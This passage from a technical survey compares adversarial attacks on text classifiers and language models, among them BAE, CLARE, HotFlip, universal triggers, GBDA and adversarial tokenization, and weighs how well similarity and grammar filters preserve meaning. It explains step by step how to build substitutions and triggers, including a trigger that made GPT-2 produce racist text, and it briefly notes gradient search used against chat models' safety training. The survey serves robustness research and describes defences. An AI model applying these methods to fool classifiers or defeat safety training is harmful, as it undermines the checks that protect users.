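The similarity check is weaker than a minimum of 0.8 suggests. TextAttack quotes an author's explanation that BAE kept most of TextFooler's settings, including a comparison limited to a window of 15 words around the edit. For texts shorter than the window, the minimum was 0.1, which accepts almost anything. "The food was good" is that short, and "bad" is an adjective like "good", so both filters would probably allow the replacement. BAE also compared each edited text with the version just before it, not with the original, so a series of small changes could pass even if their combined effect was large. TextAttack's version compares each edited text with the original.

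Garg and Ramakrishnan tested several ways to combine the two kinds of edit. On Yelp reviews, they reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.0% to the following levels:

| Attack | After-attack accuracy | Average sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 27.0% | 0.833 |
| BAE, replacements only | 31.0% | 0.856 |
| BAE, insertions only | 25.0% | 0.936 |
| BAE, a replacement or an insertion at each word | 16.0% | 0.916 |
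| BAE, a replacement followed by an insertion | 12.0% | 0.871 |

When limited to replacements, BAE was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets, but stronger in 13 of 14 tests against smaller networks. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT have little effect on a classifier built from BERT. BERT-Attack's results are evidence against this explanation, because it also used BERT to attack BERT and reduced accuracy on IMDB more than TextFooler did. BAE's weaker results against BERT may be partly due to the filters it applies during the attack.

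Insertions made the attack much stronger, and some exposed clear errors. For example, BERT labelled "This film offers many delights and surprises" negative after it was changed to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". Sentence encoders tend to give insertions high similarity scores because they keep every original word, but the meaning can still change. Human sentiment labels matched the original labels slightly less often after a replacement and an insertion (82.4%) than after replacements alone (84.6%), even though the encoder scores were higher.

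### CLARE: replacing, inserting and merging

CLARE, a method by Li, Zhang and colleagues, edits text in three ways. It can replace a token, insert a new one after it, or merge two neighbouring tokens by replacing both with a single mask, which the model then fills. If the model fills the mask for "New York" with "York", the merge simply deletes "New". CLARE merges tokens only within noun phrases, because Li, Zhang and colleagues found that this made the results more grammatical.

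Let x be the original text and x_z the text after token z fills the gap. CLARE's candidate set is

B = { z : p(z | text with the gap) > a, and sim(x, x_z) > b },

where a is the minimum probability and b is the minimum sentence similarity. From this set, CLARE chooses the token that gives the victim model the lowest confidence in the correct label. It prepares the edits for all positions separately, keeps only the most damaging of the three at each position, and then applies them one by one, strongest first. Insertions and merges change the length of the text, so the results lie outside S(x), and a guarantee that covers only S(x) does not apply to them.

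With a minimum probability, the number of candidates depends on the sentence. If only a few words fit a gap, only a few pass, whereas a rule that takes the top 50 must include poor ones. TextAttack sets the minimum at 0.0005 for replacements and 0.005 for merges, sets none for insertions, and limits each kind of edit to 50 candidates.

Li, Zhang and colleagues used CLARE to attack a fine-tuned BERT classifier on AG News, a collection of news items in four categories. CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of the items and changed 6.1% of the tokens on average. BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4% and TextFooler on 56.1%. When limited to replacements, CLARE succeeded on 66.7%, so much of its lead over BERT-Attack came from its other kinds of edit.

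They also removed each part of the candidate test in turn:

| Version of CLARE | Attack success rate | Sentence similarity | Perplexity | New grammatical errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 79.1% | 0.76 | 86.0 | 0.17 |
| No minimum similarity | 82.4% | 0.70 | 86.8 | 0.13 |
| No minimum probability | 95.7% | 0.61 | 162.8 | 0.71 |

The unedited texts had a perplexity of 62.8. Without the minimum probability, CLARE drew 200 random tokens for each gap and used only the similarity test. Almost every attack then succeeded, but the edited texts were much less fluent and less similar to the originals. The similarity test had little effect on fluency, as one would expect, since a word such as "bad" can fit a gap fluently even if it changes the meaning.

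### Comparing settings and results

The settings below come from the three papers and from TextAttack's record of what their authors used, except for the candidate limit and the minimum probabilities for CLARE, which are TextAttack's own.

| | BERT-Attack | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the masked language model | Full text | Text with a gap | Text with a gap |
| Edits | Replace | Replace, insert | Replace, insert, merge |
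| Candidates | 48 per token | 50 per gap | 50 per kind of edit |
| Minimum probability | None | None | 0.0005 to replace, 0.005 to merge |
| Minimum similarity | 0 to 0.7, applied after the attack | 0.8, in a 15-word window | 0.7, in a 15-word window |
| Other filters | Antonyms, in sentiment tasks | Part of speech, for replacements | Noun phrases only, for merges |

OpenAttack uses different default values. Its version of BERT-Attack defaults to 36 candidates, with the antonym filter off. It also has a cut-off of 0.3, but applies it to BERT's raw scores, which are not probabilities and can be far larger than 1. Its version of BAE also has a default score cut-off of 0.3, while TextAttack's has none.

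Such differences can greatly affect published success rates. Li, Ma and colleagues reported that BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 10.6%, a success rate of about 89%. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 63.4% when they gave every attack the same similarity check. Ni and colleagues measured 47.7% against a classifier based on a small version of RoBERTa, counting only edits with a similarity above 0.5 and fewer than 25% of the words changed. All the attacked models were small classifiers of a kind common around 2020.

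### Which source of candidates works best

Ni and colleagues tested the effect of the candidate words by changing their source and keeping the rest of the attack the same.

At each step, the attack randomly substitutes, inserts or removes a word. It then keeps the change with a probability that is higher if the change reduces the victim model's confidence and preserves sentence similarity. The victim was a small news classifier tested on AG News. The attack took nearest neighbours from BERT's own word vectors, not from counter-fitted ones.

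| Source of candidates | Attack success rate | Sentence similarity | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.1% | 0.723 | 15.1% | 260 |
| Nearest neighbours | 72.9% | 0.770 | 14.0% | 201 |
| Masked language model | 81.1% | 0.703 | 15.3% | 178 |
| Masked language model and nearest neighbours | 93.1% | 0.822 | 10.3% | 133 |

The nearest-neighbour row uses ordinary straight-line distance between vectors. Two other distance measures gave success rates of 63.1% and 70.2%.

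Of the single sources in the table, the masked language model gave the highest success rate and the most fluent text, but also the lowest similarity to the original. This fits the "good" and "bad" example. Combining the model with nearest neighbours improved every measure.

When choosing a substitute, Ni and colleagues' attack gives half of the probability to the k nearest neighbours and 40% to the masked language model's top k candidates, shared equally within each list. The other 10% follows the model's full distribution. Ignoring that last 10%, a word on both lists has a probability of 0.9/k, compared with 0.5/k or 0.4/k for a word on only one. The attack therefore favours words that both fit the sentence and are close to the original, which helps to explain the improvement.

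This is good evidence that the two sources complement each other, but it comes from one small victim model and one collection of news items. A sentence encoder, not people, produced the similarity scores, and the attack used sentence similarity to decide which edits to keep. WordNet's success rate may be low partly because it has no entries for many words.

OpenAttack's optional antonym filter keeps only the BERT candidates that also appear on a list of similar words, or all of them if the original word has no entry in that list. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) describes an attack on models that process both images and text. The attack takes candidates from counter-fitted vectors and uses BERT-Attack's method only for words that have no such vector, on the grounds that masked language models often propose inconsistent substitutes.

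### Substitutes from large language models

Some attacks on large language models still use BERT to propose candidate words. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) presents an attack that hides verbs and plural nouns in the model's input and uses BERT to fill the gaps. It selects candidates by the similarity of their BERT word vectors, and the minimum similarity required changes as the attack proceeds.

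An attacker can also ask a large language model for substitutes directly. "Self-Fool Word Sub", which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, instructs a large language model to replace words with synonyms while preserving the meaning. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses this method as a baseline for its own attack. Devalla and colleagues similarly prompted a language model for synonyms of Indian-language keywords, but their method produced a fixed list. An attacker who supplies the whole sentence can instead get substitutes that suit it.

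The main change with a large language model is that the attacker can ask it to keep the same meaning. A masked language model only estimates which words are likely in a gap, and its user cannot tell it that "bad" is unacceptable. Even when instructed to keep the meaning, the large language model may choose a word with a different meaning or change more of the sentence than the attacker wanted, so the attacker still has to check the result.

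A large language model should also make the substitutions more fluent. BERT fills a gap with one token, while a large language model can write a phrase of any length and adjust the words around it, for example by changing "a" to "an". It can also write rare words without listing Kᵗ combinations. But this flexibility makes the perturbation rate harder to control, and a rewritten sentence may no longer count as a word substitution.

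Prompting a large language model usually takes more computation per proposal than running BERT. An 8-billion-parameter model has about 70 times as many parameters as the usual version of BERT, and it writes its answer one token at a time, while BERT-Attack gets 48 candidates for every token from a single run. An attacker who asks for a few good substitutes may offset some of this computation by sending fewer queries to the victim model. Researchers could measure the net effect on computation and validity by repeating the test of Ni and colleagues with a prompted language model as another source of candidates and having people judge whether the substitutions preserve the meaning.

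## Candidate tokens ranked by the model's gradient

With word lists and masked language models, the attacker first finds words that suit the original word or its sentence, then queries the victim model to find which cause an error. In a white-box attack, the attacker can instead choose candidates using the victim model's gradient, which estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would increase the model's error. The estimate takes little compute but is often wrong, so most attacks use it only to shortlist candidates.

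### The HotFlip estimate

Let J be the loss, a number that measures the victim model's error on a text. Suppose token a stands at position i and has the vector e_a, and let gᵢ be the gradient of J with respect to that vector. If the vector changes by a small amount Δ, the loss changes by about gᵢ · Δ. Replacing a with b changes the vector by e_b − e_a, so

change in loss ≈ gᵢ · (e_b − e_a).

Ebrahimi and colleagues derived this for HotFlip in a slightly different form. They wrote each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Replacing a with b changes this vector by −1 at a's place and +1 at b's, which gives an estimated change of ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that looking up a token's vector in a table is equivalent to multiplying its one-hot vector by the table, and a multiplication has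 a gradient. So ∂J/∂x_b = gᵢ · e_b, and the two forms give the same number.

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model produce the gradient at every position. Scoring the vocabulary then takes one dot product per token. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that this scoring takes less computation than a single run of any model they attacked. Without these scores, an attacker would need about 600,000 runs to test every swap in a 20-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000.

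HotFlip first used the estimate on characters. It treats an insertion as a series of swaps, because every later character in the word moves one place to the right. To avoid favouring long series, it divides the total estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps. On news items, the attack made a classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence in more than 90% of attempts. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% on the original items to 85.7% on the edited ones.

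The formula doesn't include any measure of meaning, so at word level the top-ranked token may be an antonym or an unrelated word. The word version of HotFlip therefore needs strict constraints, including a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 between the original word and its replacement. One of the few edits that passed replaced "good" with "terrific" in a review that said "enigma" was a good name for a "deliberately obtuse" film. The classifier changed its label, which was a mistake because the review was still hostile.

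The same formula can rank positions instead of candidates. If e_b is the vector of a blank token, the formula estimates how much each existing token contributes to the output. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses this estimate to divide a reward model's score among the tokens of a response.

### A case where the estimate is wrong

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with two-dimensional vectors, and the loss at one position is J(x, y) = 4x − x² + y. The current token, a, has the vector (1, 1) and a loss of 4. The gradient is (4 − 2x, 1), which equals (2, 1) at a.

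| Replacement | Vector | Difference from a | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | (1.5, 2) | (0.5, 1) | +2 | +1.75 |
| c | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| d | (4, 1) | (3, 0) | +6 | −3 |

An attacker who relies on the estimate chooses d, which lowers the model's loss. As x increases from 1, the loss rises until x = 2 and then falls. The gradient gives only the slope at a, so the estimate doesn't account for the peak.

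In this example, the estimate is too high by the square of the horizontal distance, which is 0.25 for b and 9 for d. For smooth functions, the leading part of the error is ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so doubling Δ quadruples this term. The formula also tends to rank distant tokens highly. Since gᵢ · e_a is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on gᵢ · e_b, which can be very large when e_b is a long vector.

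### Shortlisting and exact evaluation

Attackers usually fix this by taking the k tokens with the highest estimates, running the model on each edited text, and keeping the token that gives the highest actual loss. With k = 2, the attacker in the example would test d and b and choose b, the best token available. This takes k extra runs for each position, far fewer than testing the whole vocabulary. Wallace and colleagues used 20 candidates in their attacks on sentiment classifiers and found that testing several greatly improved the results.

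Another remedy is to apply the estimate only to nearby tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this to find glitch tokens, which are rare vocabulary entries that a language model can't repeat correctly. The method estimates a score for the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token, computes the exact score for the eight with the best estimates, and moves to the one with the highest exact score. It found an average of 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 it proposed, about 10% more than earlier detectors. This result reflects the whole method, including a new score for uncertainty, so it doesn't show how much the restriction to neighbours helped. The restriction also rules out distant tokens that would have worked.

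Synonym attacks already limit candidates to neighbours of the original word, but they usually measure distance in counter-fitted vectors. The accuracy of the gradient estimate depends on distance in the victim model's own vectors, where two words that are close in the counter-fitted vectors may be far apart.

Cardoso and colleagues aim to find texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. To choose candidate tokens, their method alternates at random between the gradient's ranking and the model's own predictions for the position being changed.

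### Guided edits compared with random ones

Any model does worse when someone replaces enough of its input, so a test of gradient guidance needs a control. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, chose positions at random in 300 Wikipedia passages. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist the 50 tokens with the highest estimated increase in loss, tested each one, and made the swap that increased the loss most, if any did. The control put a random token at each position that the attack had changed.

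The loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. A rise of 1 means the typical probability fell by a factor of about 2.7.

| Model | Guided, 5% of tokens | Random, 5% | Guided, 30% of tokens | Random, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
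| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

GPT-2's loss on the unedited passages was 3.92. At the 30% setting, guided edits raised it by 7.11, about 55% more than the 4.60 increase from random edits. The models' continuations changed less sharply. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), GPT-2's continuations scored 0.64 after guided edits and 0.57 after random ones.

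The gradient explains only part of this gap. The attack kept the worst of 50 tokens at each position, while the control drew a single token, so an attacker who tested 50 random tokens would also beat that control. Chan and colleagues varied the length of the shortlist in a separate test on GPT-2 at the 30% setting. The loss was 8.91 with only the top-ranked token, not far above the 8.52 from random edits, and 11.65 with 100 tokens. The comparison is rough because the attack skips swaps that don't increase the loss, so it may have changed fewer tokens when it had only one candidate to try. Still, it suggests that computing each candidate's exact loss contributes more than ranking the candidates by gradient. A control with 50 random candidates would settle the question.

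The models in the table are small, and neither kind of edit tries to preserve meaning. The results therefore measure disruption, and a higher loss on an edited passage does not necessarily mean the model made a mistake.

Researchers have also used gradient-guided token search against the safety training of chat models, as *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes. Tamber and colleagues use HotFlip swaps against rankers and reward models.

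### One trigger for many inputs

So far the attacker has computed a new edit for each text. Wallace and colleagues instead looked for universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that cause a chosen output when an attacker adds them to any input. If ỹ is the output the attacker wants, L is the loss for that output and F is the victim model, the best trigger s is the one that minimizes

the average of L(ỹ, F(s followed by t)) over many texts t.

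To make a sentiment classifier label favourable reviews negative, the search starts by placing "the the the" in front of each review in a batch. It computes the gradient of the loss for "negative" at each of the three positions and averages it over the batch. It then uses the HotFlip formula to rank the vocabulary, this time by the largest decrease in that loss, and tests the top candidates on the same batch. The search repeats these steps until the trigger stops changing.

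Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their triggers, because adding insults to a review would really make it less favourable. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced a small classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. These words express no opinion of the film, so the changed labels are clear errors. One-word triggers reduced this accuracy to 46% and ten-word triggers to 13%.

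The evidence is harder to interpret for SNLI, where the model decides whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the front of the second sentence made one model answer "contradiction" for 99.4% of the pairs whose correct label was entailment, but "nobody" can negate a sentence, so that answer may be correct. Another trigger, "sad", usually changed the answer to "neutral", which is defensible if the first sentence mentions no sadness.

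A follow-up test gives better evidence that the models were at fault. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the training data went with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ].

"Nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction of any word. A second test skipped the gradient search and added other words with strong associations. One of them, "tv", reduced the model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%, although it is not a negation. The model had evidently learned to treat certain words as signs of a label, regardless of what the two sentences meant.

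Triggers often work on models that the attacker never examined. "Nobody" reduced entailment accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5% on a third SNLI model that the search did not use. A six-token trigger that made the smallest GPT-2 produce racist text had the same effect on a version three times as large. An attacker can therefore compute a trigger once and share it with people who have no access to any model's gradients.

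Nonsense phrases are easy to notice, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can catch them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that still work but look natural to people. Both kinds of trigger, like CLARE's insertions, produce texts outside S(x).

### Replacing a choice with a probability

HotFlip estimates the effect of each swap separately. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents GBDA, an attack that adjusts all positions together by giving every token in the vocabulary a probability at every position. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of size V, GBDA stores an n × V table of numbers, Θ, and converts each row into probabilities. Each row starts with nearly all its probability on the original token.

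The model needs a vector at each position, so GBDA supplies a weighted average:

e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ eⱼ,

where πᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. In the four-token example, equal probabilities for a and b give the vector (1.25, 1.5), which belongs to no token. But small changes in the probabilities move this vector smoothly, so the attacker can use ordinary gradient descent.

A model might make an error on such an average and on none of the real tokens behind it. GBDA reduces this risk with a technique called the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise rᵢⱼ before computing the probabilities:

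πᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + rᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + rᵢᵥ)/T).

When the temperature T is low, almost all the weight falls on one token, and which token that is varies with the noise. The inputs used in the optimization are therefore close to real texts. GBDA minimizes the sum of three terms: an attack loss, which reaches zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a set margin; a penalty for text that is improbable under a language model; and a penalty for low similarity to the original. It measures similarity with BERTScore, an evaluation metric that compares texts using context-dependent token vectors. The attacker then draws real texts from the optimized probabilities until one changes the victim's label.

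With up to 100 draws per text, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for BERT-Attack. Guo and colleagues also computed the probabilities on GPT-2 and tested texts drawn from them on BERT, using only BERT's labels. Accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries, while BERT-Attack needed 213 queries and BERT's scores. These query counts exclude the work of computing the probabilities, which takes about 20 seconds per text and requires full access to GPT-2.

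The penalties make edits more fluent but do not ensure that they preserve the label. In one news item, accession talks with Turkey became talks with Barcelona, and in another, "personal computers" became "personal consumers". In another published example, a pair of sentences about pesticides, "There is no assigned value" became "There is varying assigned value". BERT's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which looks correct for the edited pair.

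GBDA can only replace tokens, because each row of Θ belongs to a fixed position. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) uses the same relaxation to choose pieces of words, and penalizes changes in appearance and length.

The optimization also works on tokens, but most systems take text and tokenize it themselves, so the tokens can change. Guo and colleagues give the example of an attack that chooses the tokens "jui" and "cy". Together they form "juicy", which the victim's tokenizer splits into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed in this way, and the reported accuracies account for this.

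### The same text cut into different tokens

If a model's answer depends on how a word is split into tokens, an attacker can change the tokens without changing any characters. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the word "revolution". Suppose the vocabulary contains the whole word, every single letter, and the pieces "re", "ol" and "ution". The usual tokenization is the single token "revolution", but "re-v-ol-ution" also spells the word, and so do its ten separate letters. This vocabulary allows nine tokenizations of the word, and the number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

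The candidates at each step are different tokenizations of the same string. A reader sees the same text in every case, so the candidates need no check on meaning, and any change from a right answer to a wrong one is the model's error. But the attacker must be able to send tokens directly, because a service that accepts only text will tokenize it in the usual way.

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most b's. The model answered 94.0% of the questions correctly with the usual tokenization and 64.2% with random tokenizations. Accuracy fell to 6.1% when they chose tokenizations using a search that Geh and colleagues published in 2025. The search makes small changes to the tokenization and keeps those that most favour a wrong answer over the right one. It uses the model's answer probabilities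 and needs no gradient.

Spelling questions are an extreme case, because the model has to know which letters each token contains. Steger and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on standard question sets, with ten solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning:

| Question set | Subject | Accuracy, usual tokens | Accuracy, random tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Game | Spelling | 83.9% | 70.3% |
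| ARC-E | School science | 78.1% | 71.3% |
| COPA | Cause and effect | 92.0% | 84.6% |
| CSQA | Common sense | 68.3% | 63.0% |
| HellaSwag | Likely continuations | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 81.4% | 79.5% |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 52.4% | 45.1% |

Outside spelling, random tokenization cost between 1.9 and 7.4 points. A deliberate search would presumably cost more.

The remedy is to vary the tokenization during training. An existing method, StochasTok, picks a token at random, splits it into two smaller tokens, and repeats. Steger and colleagues found that it produces some tokenizations more often than others and never produces certain ones. For example, it cannot produce "re-vol-ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because its first split would have to create one of them. Their replacement, Uniform-K, fixes the number of extra splits and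 draws with equal probability from all tokenizations with that number.

After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, the 1-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on normally tokenized spelling questions. When training added an average of one extra split per token, the model no longer lost accuracy on random tokenizations. It still made many errors under the deliberate search, but it scored 69.6%, compared with 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The training adds no computation when the model is in use.

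Varying the tokenization of the solved examples in a prompt, without any training, helped much less. When the examples were tokenized fully at random, the larger model's accuracy on randomly tokenized science questions rose from 71.3% to 75.2%, but its accuracy on common-sense questions with the usual tokens fell from 68.3% to 62.3%.

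## Filters on candidates and whether the meaning survives

Every kind of candidate described so far, except alternative tokenizations, can change a text's meaning. Masked language models are a particularly poor source of synonyms. When Chiang and Lee masked words that TextFooler had replaced in news items, BERT's 30 most probable suggestions for each word included an average of only 0.08 WordNet synonyms in the right sense. Attacks therefore rely on constraints to remove bad candidates. Researchers disagree about how well these constraints work, partly because they disagree about what an edit has to preserve.

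Morris and colleagues group constraints by purpose: preserving meaning, preserving grammar, limiting how much of the text changes, and keeping readers from suspecting an alteration. Preserving the meaning usually preserves the correct label, but if a classifier has to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the label. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the label, as when "cheese" replaces "pie" in a film review.

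### What the common filters catch and miss

Many attacks require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. TextFooler checks this with an automatic tagger, which should remove "toys" from the candidates for the verb "sets". Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler still changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle". The filter accepted "motorcycle" because "biking" can also be a noun. It also let "faces" become "face" in a sentence that then read "their computer animated face are very affective".

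**Word-vector similarity.** Requiring a minimum similarity between a word and its replacement removes unrelated words and, with counter-fitted vectors, most antonyms. But this filter doesn't take the rest of the sentence into account. In one review, a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed the ending to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A motorbike is related to one sense of "ride", but the reviewer meant another. "Baffling" and "sappy" also turn the praise into criticism, so it was reasonable for the classifier to relabel the review negative.

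A sentence-encoder similarity filter compares vectors for the whole text or for a window around the edit, so it can reject words that don't suit the context. Without this filter, TextFooler produced a sentence that called the animated faces "very diction". But a sentence vector depends on every word, so replacing one important word may barely change it. For example, TextFooler replaced "powerful" with "pompous" in "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling", and the edit passed the filter even though it turns a compliment into an insult.

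Jin and colleagues found that a straight line relating encoder similarity to the share of words changed explained 94% of the variation across their classification experiments and 97% across their sentence-pair experiments. They present this fit as support for the similarity score, but it also suggests that the score depends mostly on how many words changed and much less on which ones.

**Perplexity.** A limit on perplexity removes words that make a text improbable, but it involves no comparison of meanings. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is as fluent as Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The choice of language model also matters. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, and it rated jumbles of words as very acceptable. They replaced it with a score based on the probability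 P(s) that another language model, XLNet, gives to a sentence s of length |s|:

score(s) = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|)/6)^0.8.

The denominator keeps long sentences from scoring low just because they contain more words. The drop in this score from the original text to the edited text agreed well with people's ratings of fluency.

LanguageTool, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used, found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of those from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, plurals after "a" or "an", as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294 across 3,115 texts. But Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. It also can't reject a phrase that is odd but grammatical, such as "Gargantuan character interaction" for "Great character interaction".

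**A cap on changed words.** Some versions of BERT-Attack can change at most 40% of the words. A cap prevents wholesale rewriting and probably helps the text read naturally. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* that naturalness ratings fell as the share of changed words rose, although the correlation was weak (−0.31). No useful cap can exclude every harmful edit, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In one passage from their study, TextFooler's only change turned "one of the dullest movies" into "one of the neatest movies".

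### A sentence filter that allows drift

Another weakness of TextFooler's sentence filter is that the attack, like BAE, compares each edited text with the previous version instead of the original. The filter's minimum cosine similarity of 0.878 allows an angle of about 29 degrees between successive versions. If three edits each moved the sentence vector that far in the same direction, the final text would be about 86 degrees from the original, a similarity of 0.07, even though every edit had passed the filter.

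Hauser and colleagues measured how much this matters by running TextFooler against BERT with three versions of the filter:

| Sentence filter | Attack success rate, AG News | Attack success rate, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Comparison with the previous version, as released | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Comparison with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |

The filter as released stopped almost no attacks. With the comparison corrected and the threshold unchanged, it stopped most attacks on AG News and nearly half on Yelp. Much of TextFooler's measured strength therefore came from the incorrect comparison.

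A strict sentence-similarity filter doesn't ensure that individual replacements are good. Hauser and colleagues ran BAE with a minimum sentence similarity of 0.936, higher than TextFooler's. Yet when crowd workers rated replacements in context, BAE averaged 1.85 out of 7, the lowest of the four attacks. BERT-Attack, whose minimum was only 0.2, averaged 2.55. TextFooler scored highest and was the only attack that required a minimum similarity between words.

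### Why human studies of TextFooler disagree

Jin and colleagues mixed 100 edited film-review sentences and 100 edited SNLI pairs with the originals and asked two human judges to label each text. The labels of the original and edited versions agreed in 92% of cases for the reviews and 85% for SNLI. The judges also said whether each edited sentence was similar to its original, dissimilar or ambiguous. With 1 point for similar and half a point for ambiguous, the averages were 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. Jin and colleagues concluded that people saw little difference between the two versions.

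Morris and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They showed crowd workers the original and altered passages side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether they agreed that "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Ten people rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Both were below 4 ("agree"), the minimum Morris and colleagues propose for a valid edit.

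The wording of the question can produce much of this difference. Two sentences that share 18 of their 20 words are similar, even if a changed word reverses the meaning. A judge could reasonably call "a story powerful enough" and "a story pompous enough" similar and still deny that the change preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues warn that the standard questionnaire on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, has this problem because it asks how similar two sentences are. Hauser and colleagues add that people comparing two long documents may not look closely at a few changed words.

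In a trial run, Hauser and colleagues asked workers directly whether word replacements preserve meaning, and many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" does. The researchers then added a note explaining that the question was not whether both words fit the same sentence.

In the labelling task, judges don't assess whether the meaning survived, so a judge can label both versions of a review "negative" even if the versions make different complaints. The 92% figure is therefore compatible with the 3.28 rating, and it is more relevant if the only concern is whether the classifier's new answer was wrong.

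The two studies also used different texts, victim models and judges, and Morris and colleagues did not publish ratings of the same edits under both wordings, so the size of the wording effect is unknown. The threshold of 4 is a convention, and an average rating can hide a mixture of good and bad edits. The judges also disagreed, with only about five of the ten, on average, choosing the most popular of the five answers.

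### Stricter thresholds and their cost

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler that changed "film" to "films". They set its minimum word similarity to 0.9 based on people's ratings of word pairs. To choose the minimum sentence similarity, they generated edited texts at minimums from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts at each level. At 0.98, the raters agreed on average that the meaning had survived. This minimum is not directly comparable with TextFooler's because it applies to a different encoder, a BERT model trained to judge sentence similarity. Finally, they added LanguageTool to reject any edit that introduced a grammatical error.

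| | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Texts with new grammatical errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% |
| Texts with new grammatical errors, TFAdjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

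(A separate run in the same paper gave TextFooler 91.1% on Rotten Tomatoes.) The rating for Yelp still fell just short of 4. The grammar counts are zero by design, because the same program filtered the edits and counted the errors. On the two sentence-pair datasets, which had no human ratings, success fell from 94.5% to 7.2% (SNLI) and from 95.1% to 14.8% (MNLI). TFAdjusted keeps TextFooler's greedy search, so a weaker search can't explain the drop.

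To find out which constraint mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time:

| Constraints in use | Yelp | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| No grammar checker | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| No sentence-similarity minimum | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| No word-similarity minimum | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 69.8% |

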